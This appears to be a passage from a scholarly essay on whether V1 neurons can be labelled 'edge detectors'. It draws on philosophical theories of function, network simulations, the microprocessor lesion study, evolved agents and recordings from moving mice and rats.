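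This definition is so permissive that it makes audible throbbing a function of the heart, since the heart's beat helps to explain why the circulatory system throbs audibly. Cummins answered that the value of such explanations is a matter of degree. They are worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability they explain and different in kind from it, so that the explanation rests mostly on how the parts are organised. "The cat sees edges because it has edge detectors" is a poor explanation by this standard. A better one is that cells that merely add up light and dark jointly enable the cat to see the end of a shelf, which doesn't require calling any one cell an edge detector.

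The main rival view defines a part's function by its history. Millikan (2021) contrasts "Cummins functions" with the "proper functions" she defined in a 1984 book. Roughly, a part's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why parts of that kind still exist. One advantage of this definition is that it allows a part to malfunction. Cummins required that the part be capable of doing $\varphi$, so strictly, a heart too damaged to pump does not have pumping as its function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal function that differs from Cummins's when they explain how bodies and brains work. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts Cummins's main point but suggests a historical constraint.

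Neuroscientists ordinarily seem to rely partly on evolutionary history when they assign functions to cells. Pressing on a closed eye produces a sensation of light, presumably because the pressure makes retinal ganglion cells fire. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that if only responses counted, the best-supported hypothesis would be that these cells represent both light and touch. Neuroscientists reject that hypothesis because they assume the eye evolved for seeing.

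They add that watching the whole animal may not help. Suppose a sea creature has receptors that respond to both light and touch, and it swims towards whichever receptor is active. Its behaviour fits "light receptor" and "light-and-touch receptor" equally well. If its ancestors' food tended to lie in bright water, and nothing comparable holds for touch, that history is a reason to prefer "light receptor".

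This limits what studying an agent in action can show, but it applies mainly to the historical notion. On Cummins's notion, the receptors contribute to swimming towards both, and an experiment could confirm this. The historical facts about a single V1 cell are also mostly out of reach, because evolution did not select that cell individually. Experiments on behaving animals can therefore test what a cell contributes now, but a label that means more than this rests partly on a guess about the past.

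### One circuit in two places

What a circuit's activity indicates also depends on where the circuit sits. The philosopher Martin Davies made this point in 1991 with a thought experiment, which Egan (1999) adapted in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*. A component of someone's visual system, the "visex", computes depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical component, the "audex", which computes a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two components, neither creature's behaviour would change, and neither would anything else in its head, because the components are identical.

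Davies used the case to argue that the identity of a computational mechanism depends on what it represents in its normal surroundings, so the visex and the audex are different mechanisms. Egan argued that a theory of computation should treat them as the same mechanism because both compute the same mathematical function. In her view, "depth" is an interpretation that researchers add to explain how computing this function enables the creature to see, and it is correct in a visual system but wrong in an auditory one.

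Egan holds that theories of vision do not identify states by what they represent. Her critics object that, on this view, the states these theories describe are not essentially visual. She accepts this and sees nothing wrong with it. *Content Computation and Externalism* describes her side as the majority.

Both sides of the dispute agree that nobody could tell, by examining the component alone, whether it deals with depth or with sound. This agreement matters more for functional labels than the dispute does. The component alone can support a mathematical description, such as the Gabor formula for a simple cell, but not the readout claim. Egan makes the same point about edges in her reading of Marr's theory of vision. The structures that Marr called edges sometimes correspond to a change in depth or in the direction a surface faces, and sometimes only to a change in lighting or in how much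 light the surface reflects. They count as representing this mixed set of things because of the world the visual system works in, and in a different world the same calculation could track something else.

The thought experiment assumes that the swapped component stays the same, but living tissue can change. In *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway and reported that cells in the auditory cortex became tuned to visual orientation. In a companion study, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur trained such ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light reached only the rewired pathway, the animals responded to it as a light. The new surroundings changed what the tissue indicated and, during development, also what it computed.

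### Do functions change with context?

The philosopher Daniel Burnston argues in *Functional localisation* that a part's function can also change from moment to moment within one brain, as the part's surroundings change. His main example is the middle temporal area (MT), which textbooks describe as the part of the monkey's visual cortex that represents motion. More than 93% of MT cells also represent roughly how far away an object is. Their tuning for distance is independent of their tuning for motion, and many are tuned for distance even when nothing moves. Most MT cells also respond to the slant and tilt of surfaces. The same burst of spikes could indicate leftward motion on one occasion and nearness on another.

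Burnston opposes what he calls absolutism, the view that each brain area has one function in every context. He would replace "MT represents motion" with an open list, on which MT represents motion in some contexts and distance in others, and to which researchers can add as they try new conditions. He argues that the known entries still guide research, because the default guess in a new situation is that the area does one of the things already on its list. This is his reply to the objection that a list which can always grow predicts nothing. He also thinks researchers can use the lists to tell areas apart. For instance, V4 also represents depth, but it responds to shapes that bulge towards the viewer, which MT cannot represent.

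Egan's argument suggests that MT could still be assigned a single function if we described the calculation it performs instead of the information it carries. Burnston answers that no single computational model covers everything MT does, and that descriptions general enough to do so apply to nearly every area of the brain, so they don't distinguish MT from other areas.

In a related argument about V1, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Ian Gold's *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?* (2009) asks whether neuroscience can keep the concept of a receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel treated the field as a fixed property of the cell, which allowed them to build complex fields out of simple ones. Later recordings suggest that a V1 cell's field depends on the stimulus used to measure it. A line outside the mapped region may produce no spikes by itself yet change the cell's response to a line inside it. Many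 modellers keep the map and add a correction for the surroundings. But if the corrections have to differ for each kind of scene, the predictions no longer come from the map.

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, defends stable functions against Burnston by separating competence from performance. A fluent speaker who says nothing is still competent in the language. Likewise, MT can have the function of signalling motion while a monkey looks at a still picture, or even if the monkey never sees anything move. A part can get such a competence from evolution, development, learning or the brain's moment-to-moment control, and it keeps the competence despite occasional failures. Context determines which competence the part exercises, but some changes of context, such as damage to the surrounding network, can alter the competence itself.

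Burnston had anticipated a similar objection and replied that neuroscientists want to know what MT contributes to a given piece of behaviour, and that the answer varies. Barack responds that scientific explanations generalise over many episodes and must allow for some in which a part fails. He seems right that a variable performance is compatible with a stable competence, so a V1 cell can keep its label even though it detects nothing when the cat's eyes are closed. But a label that describes only competence is weaker than the original. If MT is competent to signal motion, coarse distance and slant, someone who wants to predict its spikes still has to know the context, as Burnston said.

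Simple labels can also be defended on practical grounds. According to *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson regard assigning functions to parts as a research strategy with a good record in biochemistry, cell biology, genetics and neuroscience. The strategy works quickly because it relies on strong assumptions, and it produces systematic errors where those assumptions fail. On this view, "edge detector" is a first guess that proved useful by suggesting experiments.

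Burnston raises a difficulty that bears on the readout claim. If MT's activity represents motion at one moment and distance at another, the areas that receive it must treat it differently at those moments, and something in the brain has to arrange this. Recording from MT alone cannot reveal that arrangement. His example does not apply directly to V1 because, as he notes, researchers usually divide V1 into separate populations for orientation, colour and displacement, which they cannot do in MT.

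### A network that judges curvature

Simulations have a major advantage over these arguments because anyone can look up the right answer. Lehky and Sejnowski used one to test the inference from a cell's receptive field to its function. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, began by asking why most V1 cells prefer oriented bars and edges when object boundaries take up little of most images. They also asked whether the same cells' weaker responses to texture and gradual changes of brightness carry useful information.

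One thing that gradual changes of brightness reveal is the shape of a surface. Take a matt surface that bulges towards the viewer with curvature $\kappa$ along the $x$ direction, so that its height is $z=-\kappa x^2/2$. If the slopes are shallow, its brightness is roughly

$$I(x)\approx l_z-l_x\frac{dz}{dx}=l_z+\kappa\, l_x\, x,$$

where $l_x$ and $l_z$ are the sideways and frontal parts of the direction to the light. Brightness climbs steadily across the surface, and it climbs faster the more the surface curves. A filter with a light region beside a dark one measures such a climb even though there is no edge anywhere. For the edge-type Gabor filter with $\sigma=0.4\lambda$, a steady ramp that passes from $-c$ to $+c$ over a width of $4\sigma$ produces about 13% of the response to a sharp edge between the same two levels. On the edge-detector reading, that 13% is an error. For a system that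 judges curvature, it is a measurement.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to make this judgement, and they published a longer analysis in 1990. The network had 122 input units that imitated the "on"-centre and "off"-centre cells that supply V1. These fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units. The pictures showed smoothly curved surfaces, called paraboloids, lit from varying directions. At any point, a surface curves most along one direction and least along the direction at right angles to it, and these two values are its principal curvatures. The output units had to represent both curvatures and their orientation. Each output unit was broadly tuned, so it took several of them together to specify an answer.

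The connections started with random weights. After each picture the training program compared every output $o_k$ with the correct value $d_k$ and changed each weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduced the error:

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_k (d_k-o_k)^2,\qquad \Delta w=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

with $\varepsilon$ setting the size of the step. This procedure is called backpropagation. Nothing in $E$ refers to edges or bars, and the training pictures contained none.

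Lehky and Sejnowski then examined the hidden units as a physiologist would. Many had elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, and they responded to bars of light much as simple cells do. A physiologist who recorded from such a unit without knowing how the network came about would have called it a bar or edge detector.

To find out how the network used these units, they looked at the projective fields. The effect of hidden unit $j$ on output unit $k$ is its activation $h_j$ multiplied by the weight $w_{jk}$, so the hidden unit's projective field is the list of its 24 outgoing weights. The weights formed patterns when laid out on a grid by the orientation and kind of curvature that each output unit represented. Some hidden units excited the output units for one orientation of curvature and inhibited those for others. Other hidden units excited the "convex" output units and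 inhibited the "concave" ones, or the reverse, largely regardless of orientation. These patterns were not visible in the hidden units' responses to bars.

The label is fairly accurate about what these units respond to, which is bars and edges, but it is wrong about how later units use their activity. Later units use it as evidence about curvature, which a label based on bars would have hidden.

A defender of labels can fairly say that only the word "edge" is wrong. Such a unit measures the change in brightness across a line at a particular angle, however the output layer uses that measurement, and Egan would say much the same of the visex. This description is worth keeping, but it implies far less than "detector" does.

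As with sparse coding, the resemblance to simple cells does not show that V1 serves the same purpose as the simulation. The researchers had also decided in advance what each of the network's output units stood for, whereas the projective field of a V1 cell in a brain consists of other cells whose functions are just as uncertain.

Turner, Salganicoff and colleagues (1989), in *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination*, complained that networks of this kind often push the problem back one level, because someone still has to work out what the trained network computes. They trained their own network to judge the slant of textured surfaces, using 192 textures at six angles. Its inputs were the outputs of Gabor filters at six places in the image. Some hidden units developed an excitatory band with inhibitory flanks, like a simple cell's receptive field. But because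 of the inputs, one axis of the map was position and the other was spatial frequency, so the tilt of the band corresponded to how quickly the texture became finer towards the far end of the surface, which is quite different from what the same pattern means in a simple cell.

### A microprocessor running three games

Tracing connections was easy in a network of 173 units. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a much larger system that engineers understand completely. This 1970s chip ran early Apple and Atari machines. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors using a circuit that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

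"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compared how often each transistor switched with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors had tuning curves that resembled those of neurons in V1. But it was clear from the wiring that these transistors had no direct part in setting a pixel's brightness, and that their activity was related to it only through a long chain of operations.

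For the lesions, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these transistors were needed only for Donkey Kong, and a researcher following the usual logic of lesion studies might label them "Donkey Kong transistors".

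No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. The game's instructions are in its program, and the chip carries out whatever program it receives. A typical transistor belongs to a small circuit such as a full adder, which takes three binary digits and returns their sum as two digits. If only one of the games tested uses a particular operation while starting up, a fault in that operation stops only that game. Testing a different set of games would have made a different set of transistors appear specialised.

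The lesion results were correct. Donkey Kong does not start without that transistor, and on Cummins's definition the transistor contributes to the chip's ability to run the game. The mistake was to infer the role claim "this part is for Donkey Kong" from these results. The brightness curves are misleading in a different way, because they suggest a readout claim that is inconsistent with the wiring.

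The study contains a good example of a stable label, although it is often taken as an argument against labels in general. "Adder" holds in all three games and in every other program the chip runs. An adder may update a score at one moment and the position of a barrel at the next, so its digits mean different things while it performs the same operation. The adder fits both Barack's stable competence and Egan's computation without a fixed content. The lesions did not reveal its function because three games are far too few to distinguish a part that adds numbers from a part that runs Donkey Kong.

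It is unclear how far this carries over to brains. A chip has little redundancy, so a single fault can stop everything, whereas an animal can usually lose a neuron without any visible effect. The games are also programs that the chip reads from memory, and nothing in an animal's brain corresponds closely to loading a new game. The parts of a brain may also match behaviours more closely than the parts of a general-purpose chip do, in which case lesions would mislead less. The study shows that these methods can lead researchers to assign a wrong label with confidence in at least one working system, but it cannot show how often this happens in V1.

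### Agents with bodies

Starting a game requires no player, so the chip's outputs never changed what it received next. The agents that Randall Beer, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University and later Indiana University, has simulated since around 1990 do have this loop. Each has a simple body, a few sensors and a handful of model neurons that obey

$$\tau_i\frac{dy_i}{dt}=-y_i+\sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j+\theta_j)+I_i.$$

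Here $y_i$ is the state of neuron $i$ and $\tau_i$ sets how slowly it changes. The sum adds up the outputs of the other neurons, weighted by $w_{ji}$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $\theta_j$ is a constant for each neuron. $I_i$ is the input from the sensors. Beer found the weights with a program that imitates evolution. It started from random networks, kept those whose agents did best, and varied them over many generations.

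In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (1995), Beer analysed networks evolved to make an insect-like body walk. Each leg had five neurons and a sensor for its angle. Some of these networks produced a stepping rhythm only while the sensor was connected. As the leg swung back, its changing angle shifted the level towards which the neurons were settling. The neurons then lifted the foot and swung the leg forward, which changed the angle again. When Beer cut the connection and held the input constant, the neurons settled to a steady level.

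This network makes the agent walk, but someone who recorded from it in isolation, as Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a paralysed cat, would conclude that it had nothing to do with rhythm. Other networks, evolved without the sensor, kept up the rhythm by themselves. The two kinds of walker can look alike from the outside, even though their neurons give opposite results in isolation. This undermines even response claims, at least those measured with the body disconnected and then applied to the moving agent.

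*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) describes later agents that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. They moved left and right along the ground and sensed the objects through seven rays, each of which measured how near an object was. The best agent first moved under the object, then scanned it from side to side, and only afterwards stayed put or moved away. Its own movement caused most of the changes in its ray readings during the scan.

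To find out when the agent decided between the shapes, Beer replaced the circle with a diamond, or the reverse, at different points during the fall. The agent treated the object as the new shape if the swap came early and as the original shape if it came late. It committed gradually between these points, so there was no single moment when a neuron could have signaled "diamond". An experimenter who held the agent in place and showed it still shapes could find neurons that responded more to diamonds. But calling one of them a diamond detector would leave out the scanning that makes the shapes distinguishable. The label is therefore weak as a claim about the neuron's role, because the discrimination depends on the neurons, the body and the falling object together.

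Eduardo Izquierdo and Thomas Buhrmann came close to building the visex and the audex. In *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks* (2008), they evolved one small network to control two bodies, one that walked on a leg and one that steered towards the source of a chemical. The network had the same weights in both bodies and received no signal indicating which one it was in. They traced the difference in behaviour to the way each body fed its movements back into the neurons. In Egan's thought experiment, the swapped component goes on behaving as before. In this network, each neuron followed the same rule in both bodies, as Egan would expect, but the neuron's activity differed because its input depended on the body.

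These agents show that neural activity can depend this much on the loop through the body, but not how much of the activity in V1 does. Their designers also chose tasks that reward movement, and nothing in the evolutionary procedure encouraged separate parts to do separate jobs. The agents have so few neurons that each one probably has to take part in most of what the agent does, whereas V1 has enough cells for some to specialise.

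## Recordings from moving mice and rats

Beer's simulated agents show what can happen when a nervous system controls its own input. Testing how far this applies to V1 requires recordings from moving animals, and most of these recordings have come from mice and rats. Mice can run on a ball while their heads are fixed under a microscope, and both species can carry electrodes as they move around a cage.

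A head-fixed mouse can run and its pupils can dilate, but it can't turn its head to look at something. If its head is free, the experimenter has to work out what image is falling on its retina. Researchers therefore began by giving the animals partial freedom of movement.

### Running on a ball

Niell and Stryker (2010), in *Modulation of visual responses by behavioral state in mouse visual cortex*, studied awake mice whose heads were clamped while they stood or ran on a freely rotating ball. When a mouse went from standing to running, most of its V1 neurons more than doubled their firing in response to visual stimuli. Their selectivity and their firing without a stimulus did not change. Tuning in the awake mice was similar to earlier findings under anaesthesia. A few cells with narrow spikes, a shape typical of inhibitory neurons, instead fired spontaneously during running and were suppressed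 by visual stimuli.

Niell and Stryker saw no such increase in the LGN, so they concluded that the change did not come from the eye. But *Locomotion modulates specific functional cell types in the mouse visual thalamus* (2018) later reported that running alters the size of responses in the LGN as well as in V1, and the review *Walking humans and running mice* (2023) lists effects as early as the output of the retina. The doubling also doesn't occur in all mammals. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* (2024) found only small changes in marmoset monkeys, mostly decreases.

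Still, this supports the response claim, at least in mice. A V1 cell that prefers vertical borders while the mouse stands still will probably also prefer them while the mouse runs.

### What a change of gain does to a label

Multiplying a neuron's response by a factor set by something else is called gain modulation. In its simplest form, the firing rate $r$ is

$$r=g\times d(\theta),$$

where $d$ is the visual drive from a border tilted by $\theta$ degrees from vertical, and $g$ is the gain. Take an invented cell whose drive is 12 spikes per second for a vertical border and halves at a tilt of 25°:

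$$d(\theta)=12\times 2^{-(\theta/25)^2}.$$

Suppose the gain is 1 when the mouse stands and 2 when it runs.

| Border | Rate when standing (spikes/s) | Rate when running (spikes/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 12 | 24 |
| Tilted 25° | 6 | 12 |
| Tilted 50° | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In both columns, the cell responds best to vertical borders and fires twice as fast to them as to borders tilted by 25°, so its tuning is unchanged by the usual measures. But a rate of 12 spikes per second indicates a vertical border when the mouse is standing and a tilted one when it is running.

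This matters for the readout claim because a later neuron that fires whenever this cell exceeds 10 spikes per second would respond to borders within about 13° of vertical in a standing mouse and within about 28° in a running mouse. A later stage could correct for this if it also received a signal about running and divided by the gain, but then the orientation would come from the two signals together.

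Attention, like running, alters the responses of individual V1 neurons. In *Independent response modulation of visual cortical neurons by attentional and behavioral states*, Kanamori and Mrsic-Flogel (2022) trained mice to attend to different places on one side of the visual field while they ran or sat still. Neurons that running affected strongly were no more likely than others to be strongly affected by attention. The effect of running on each neuron was stable from day to day, while the effect of attention shifted as the mice repeatedly changed where they attended. A later stage that corrected only for running would still get the border wrong whenever attention moved.

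### When the tuning itself changes

Running has more varied effects on a neuron than a single gain for every stimulus. According to *Walking humans and running mice*, it can also add to a neuron's firing instead of multiplying it, make the neuron sum light over a wider area, or change which stimuli it prefers. *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas* (2025) found that in V1, the LGN and two other visual areas, tuning for the speed of a moving pattern was stronger during running.

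In *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex*, Mayer and Młynarski (2026) analysed public recordings from the Allen Institute and found that running can alter a neuron's responses to particular stimuli, not just its overall responsiveness, so its tuning differs between behavioural states. Their simulations suggest that a population of neurons could carry information about the animal's behaviour in this way and still represent the stimulus just as accurately. A label such as "prefers vertical" on a single neuron may therefore need to specify whether the animal is running.

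The cause of one such change is known in some detail. Mice have some cones sensitive to ultraviolet light and others sensitive to green. Their rods, which work in dim light, are also sensitive to green. Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, showed head-fixed mice natural scenes in ultraviolet and green. They trained a convolutional network to predict each V1 neuron's response from the image, the mouse's running speed, its pupil size, and how fast the pupil size was changing. They then optimized an image, within a contrast limit, to excite one of the network's model neurons as strongly as possible.

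This method is a systematic version of the search that Hubel and Wiesel did by hand. The chosen images have to be tested on the real neurons, because the network's predictions could be wrong. Franke and colleagues chose images for 150 neurons and showed them to the mice the next day. For more than 65% of the neurons, the image chosen for that neuron produced the strongest response.

While the mice were quiet, nearly all the neurons preferred images with more contrast in green than in ultraviolet. When the mice became active, preferences shifted towards ultraviolet, especially among neurons that cover the upper part of the visual field. In four of six mice, the shift appeared within a second. The spatial pattern in the preferred images hardly changed.

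Franke and colleagues then used eye drops to separate the effect of pupil size from the rest of the animal's state. Atropine widened the pupils of quiet mice and shifted their neurons' preferences towards ultraviolet, even though the mice weren't running. When carbachol kept the pupils small, activity no longer clearly shifted the preferences, although the neurons still fired more when the mice were active. The pupil's area can grow tenfold, which lets in enough light to shift vision from the rods to the cones. When the experimenters dimmed the pictures while atropine kept the pupils wide, the preferences moved back towards green.

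Hubel and Wiesel had put atropine in their cats' eyes too, so this kind of change could not have appeared in their recordings. The label "edge detector" holds up fairly well in this experiment because it does not specify colour. "Green edge detector" would have been wrong for many of these cells shortly after the mouse started to run. The cause was in the iris, so a search limited to V1 would not have found it.

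Franke and colleagues suggest that the shift helps mice spot birds of prey, which stand out against the sky in ultraviolet at dusk and dawn. The team could tell from the recorded neural activity whether a dark object was present, and when the mice were active, accuracy improved more for ultraviolet objects than for green ones. But the mice were only watching, and the team did not test whether mice with wide pupils are better at noticing a bird, so the shift's role in spotting predators is still a guess.

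### Cells that respond when the scene stops

When a mouse runs forward, its surroundings stream backwards across its eyes, which is called visual flow. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues linked the visual flow on a screen to the running of a head-fixed mouse, as in a real tunnel. Occasionally they stopped the flow while the mouse kept running. Some V1 neurons fired strongly when this happened, but responded less when the mouse saw the same stop while standing still.

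The usual interpretation is that such a neuron signals a prediction error, the difference between the flow that the mouse's running should produce and the flow that reaches its eyes:

$$e=k\,v_{\text{run}}-v_{\text{flow}},$$

with $v_{\text{run}}$ for running speed, $v_{\text{flow}}$ for the speed of the flow and $k$ for the normal ratio between them. A stationary screen gives no error if the mouse stands and a large one if it runs. If this is right, no list of pictures could describe what the neuron responds to, because the same picture can be an error or not. Experience seems to matter as well. Widmer and colleagues (2022) cite work from 2017 on mice raised from birth without any link between their movement and what they saw. These mice had no mismatch responses until after their first exposure to normal visual feedback.

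Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, proposed a simpler explanation. Some V1 neurons respond more strongly to stationary or slow patterns, so they fire more when the flow stops. Running increases this response, as it does most responses in V1. Suppose a neuron in a standing mouse fires 3 spikes per second when the pattern moves and 8 when it stops, and running doubles both rates. Stopping the flow then adds 5 spikes per second when the mouse is standing and 10 when it is running. Earlier studies had counted a neuron as a mismatch neuron if its firing increased when the flow stopped and the increase was at least twice as large during running. This hypothetical neuron meets both criteria without comparing the actual flow with the flow expected from running.

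To test the idea, Muzzu and Saleem showed mice striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mice did, so their running gave them no reason to expect any particular flow. In a random quarter of trials, the pattern stopped for one second. Of 1,019 neurons, 615 responded reliably to the stop, 345 by firing more and 270 by firing less. The responses were larger when the mice ran. 13% of the neurons met the old definition of a mismatch neuron, compared with published figures of 5% to 39% from experiments in which the flow depended on the mice's running.

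Muzzu and Saleem also tested eight directions of drift. An error signal about running should be strongest for front-to-back flow, which running forward produces, but the responses showed no bias towards it. They report that the orientation at which a neuron responded most to the stop tended to match the orientation it preferred in general. This evidence looks rather weak, because the two orientations were within 30° of each other in 104 of 268 neurons (39%), and about a third would be if all differences were equally likely. Their result on speed is more convincing. Neurons that fired more at the stop mostly preferred stationary patterns, and those that fired less mostly preferred fast ones.

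However, an experiment that never links flow to running can't show what the link would add. Anna Vasilevskaya and colleagues made this objection in 2023 in *Locomotion-induced gain of visual responses cannot explain visuomotor mismatch responses in layer 2/3 of primary visual cortex*. They analysed recordings from the upper layers of V1 and reported that stops in the flow produced much larger responses when the flow was linked to running than when it wasn't, and that this difference depended on the animal's experience.

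Muzzu and Saleem (2023) replied in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* that these results reinforced many of their own findings, and that the definition of a mismatch response has to change. Their notation makes it clear why. Let CR be the response to a stop in a running mouse whose flow is linked to its running (a closed loop), OR the response in a running mouse without the link (an open loop), and OS the response without the link in a stationary mouse. Then

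$$\text{CR}-\text{OS}=(\text{CR}-\text{OR})+(\text{OR}-\text{OS}).$$

The old definition used the left-hand side. Only the first bracket measures the effect of the link, while the last bracket measures how running changes an ordinary visual response. If Vasilevskaya and colleagues are right, the first bracket is well above zero, so ordinary tuning cannot be the whole explanation. But the last bracket is also above zero, so experiments that compared running mice only with stationary ones have probably counted too many mismatch neurons.

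Other results support the prediction-error account, but not conclusively. *Experience shapes chandelier cell function and structure in the visual cortex* (2024) compared two groups of V1 pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex. The group that responded little to visual stimuli responded more strongly to stops in the visual flow, which is hard to explain by visual tuning. But the same group also responded more strongly when the mice began to run, so it may just receive more input related to running. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (2025) found that the stops produced no measurable response in the upper layers of auditory cortex and no significant change in running speed or pupil size. Mismatch responses are therefore unlikely to be just a general startle.

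In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) studied the question in people in virtual reality, using scalp electrodes. Scalp recordings pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they can't show which label a single neuron should have.

An experimenter recording from a stationary mouse would probably describe one of these neurons as preferring slow patterns. Muzzu and Saleem's account implies that this description is basically right and leaves out only a gain, the amount by which running scales the response. On the prediction-error account, the description misses what the neuron signals to the rest of the brain, which is that the world is moving too slowly for the mouse's running speed.

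### Head turns in freely moving rats

In *Encoding of 3D Head Orienting Movements in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Guitchounts, Masís and colleagues (2020) left the animals alone in their home cages. Electrodes recorded from V1 around the clock while a sensor on the head measured its movements. The researchers kept the lights on for some sessions and off for others to test whether signals in V1 came from the eyes.

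General movement raised the firing of small groups of neurons by about 26% in the dark and 50% in the light. Quick head turns lowered activity in the dark and raised it in the light. About half the neurons also responded differently to turns in opposite directions, for example by firing during left turns and falling silent during right turns. A classifier that used only V1 activity identified the direction of a turn (left, right, up, down, or a tilt either way) in 45% of cases in the dark and 53% in the light, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Activity sometimes began to change well before the head moved.

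The label "edge detector" doesn't describe what a neuron is doing when it distinguishes left turns from right turns in a dark cage, where no edges are visible, even if it responds to borders when the lights are on. Guitchounts and colleagues followed 128 neurons across both conditions and found practically no correlation between their preferences in the dark and in the light.

The researchers also flashed the cage lights. The response to a flash was about 50% larger during general movement than at rest, but about one-sixth smaller than at rest during a head turn. So whether movement strengthens or weakens the response depends on which movement the rat is making, and a later stage of processing that received only a signal that the rat was moving could not correct for the change.

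To find out where the signal came from, they destroyed much of the secondary motor cortex (M2), an area involved in directing head and eye movements. In rats with these lesions, the classifier's success rate fell to 26% in the dark and 19% in the light, although V1 still responded to flashes and the rats turned their heads as often as before. A large part of the signal therefore depends on M2, but not necessarily on its direct connections to V1, since M2 also influences other areas that send input to V1. Some of the signal survived the lesions, since 26% is still about three times the rate expected from guessing.

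These results probably reflect an efference copy, a copy of a movement command sent to a sensory area. It could allow V1 to discount the visual motion caused by the rat's own movements. The recordings are consistent with this use, but rats without the signal turned normally, and nobody tested whether their vision was worse.

The 2022 review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* describes V1 neurons as "acting as edge detectors" and then notes that movement drives activity in V1 even in the dark. The two statements are compatible if the label describes only how the neurons respond to light.

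### Receptive fields in freely moving mice

Guitchounts and colleagues did not know what their rats were looking at, so they couldn't say whether a neuron kept its receptive field during free movement. Parker, Abe and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *Joint coding of visual input and eye/head position in V1*. Each of their four mice carried a miniature camera that filmed about 120° of the scene in front of the mouse, another that filmed its right eye, and a head-motion sensor. A probe in V1 recorded from many neurons at once, sometimes a hundred or more. The experimenters first mapped the neurons' receptive fields in the traditional way, by holding the mouse's head still and showing it random patterns on a screen. Then they let the same mouse explore an arena with black and white blocks, patterned walls and a monitor showing moving spots.

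The outward-facing camera moves with the head, but the retina also moves with the eye. In a freely moving mouse the eye can swing by as much as 30° either way, more than the width of a typical mouse receptive field (10 to 20°). Parker and colleagues trained a small network to take the eye's position and the head's pitch and to shift and rotate each video frame accordingly. They trained it together with a simple model of every neuron:

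$$\hat r(t)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{x,y,\tau} w(x,y,\tau)\,I(x,y,t-\tau)\Big).$$

Here $I$ is the corrected video, $\hat r$ is the predicted firing rate and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w$ are the receptive field at each time delay $\tau$. This is the same kind of model as the Gabor filter, except that the filter's shape comes from the recording.

Neighbouring points in natural video tend to have similar brightness, so averaging the frames that preceded each spike gives a blurred map that partly reflects the arena. Fitting all the weights together largely avoids this problem. To check the method, Parker and colleagues simulated neurons with known Gabor fields, ran the mouse's video through them and recovered the fields accurately.

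Across 268 neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual firing averaged 0.28, with a maximum of 0.69. That is typical for models of V1, but at 0.28 a model accounts for only about 8% of the variation in a neuron's firing. Correcting for eye movements raised the correlation by 0.06 on average. Some neurons had no usable receptive field without the correction, while for others it made little difference, presumably because the eye stays near its central position much of the time.

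Parker and colleagues then compared each neuron's field in the arena with the one they had mapped with the head fixed. They counted a field as robust if maps from the two halves of a recording agreed well. Of the neurons with robust fields in both conditions, 74% had significantly matching fields. The fields matched in position and in the arrangement of their light and dark regions. A mouse wandering among blocks receives very different input from one facing random patterns on a screen, so this result strongly supports the response claim.

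The 74% applies only to neurons that the model fits well in both conditions. Parker and colleagues also report that 39% of the fields measured during free movement significantly matched the head-fixed maps. Many of the remaining neurons may still be visual, since the method isn't suited to complex cells, but we can't tell from this experiment whether their head-fixed labels would hold during free movement.

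### Eye and head position

The same recordings contained something that no map of the visual field would show. For each neuron, Parker and colleagues compared the highest and lowest firing rates across positions of the eye or head:

$$\text{MI}=\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}+r_{\min}}.$$

A modulation index (MI) of one third means that a neuron's highest firing rate is twice its lowest. A quarter of the neurons (66 of 268) had an MI above one third for at least one measure of eye or head position.

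They also fitted a separate model that used the position of the eyes and head but not the picture. The visual model predicted firing better for 71% of the neurons, and the position model did better for the other 29%. Parker and colleagues caution that a more elaborate visual model might describe the 29% better, so these V1 neurons may not depend more on posture than on vision. A mouse that raises its head also sees a different part of the room, so the position model can predict responses to the picture that the simple visual model misses.

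Recording in nearly total darkness removes most of this doubt for some of the neurons. Of another 241 neurons, 17% still changed their firing at least twofold with position in the dark, compared with 31% in the light. Position therefore influences V1 independently of what the animal sees, although the 31% may include some visual effects.

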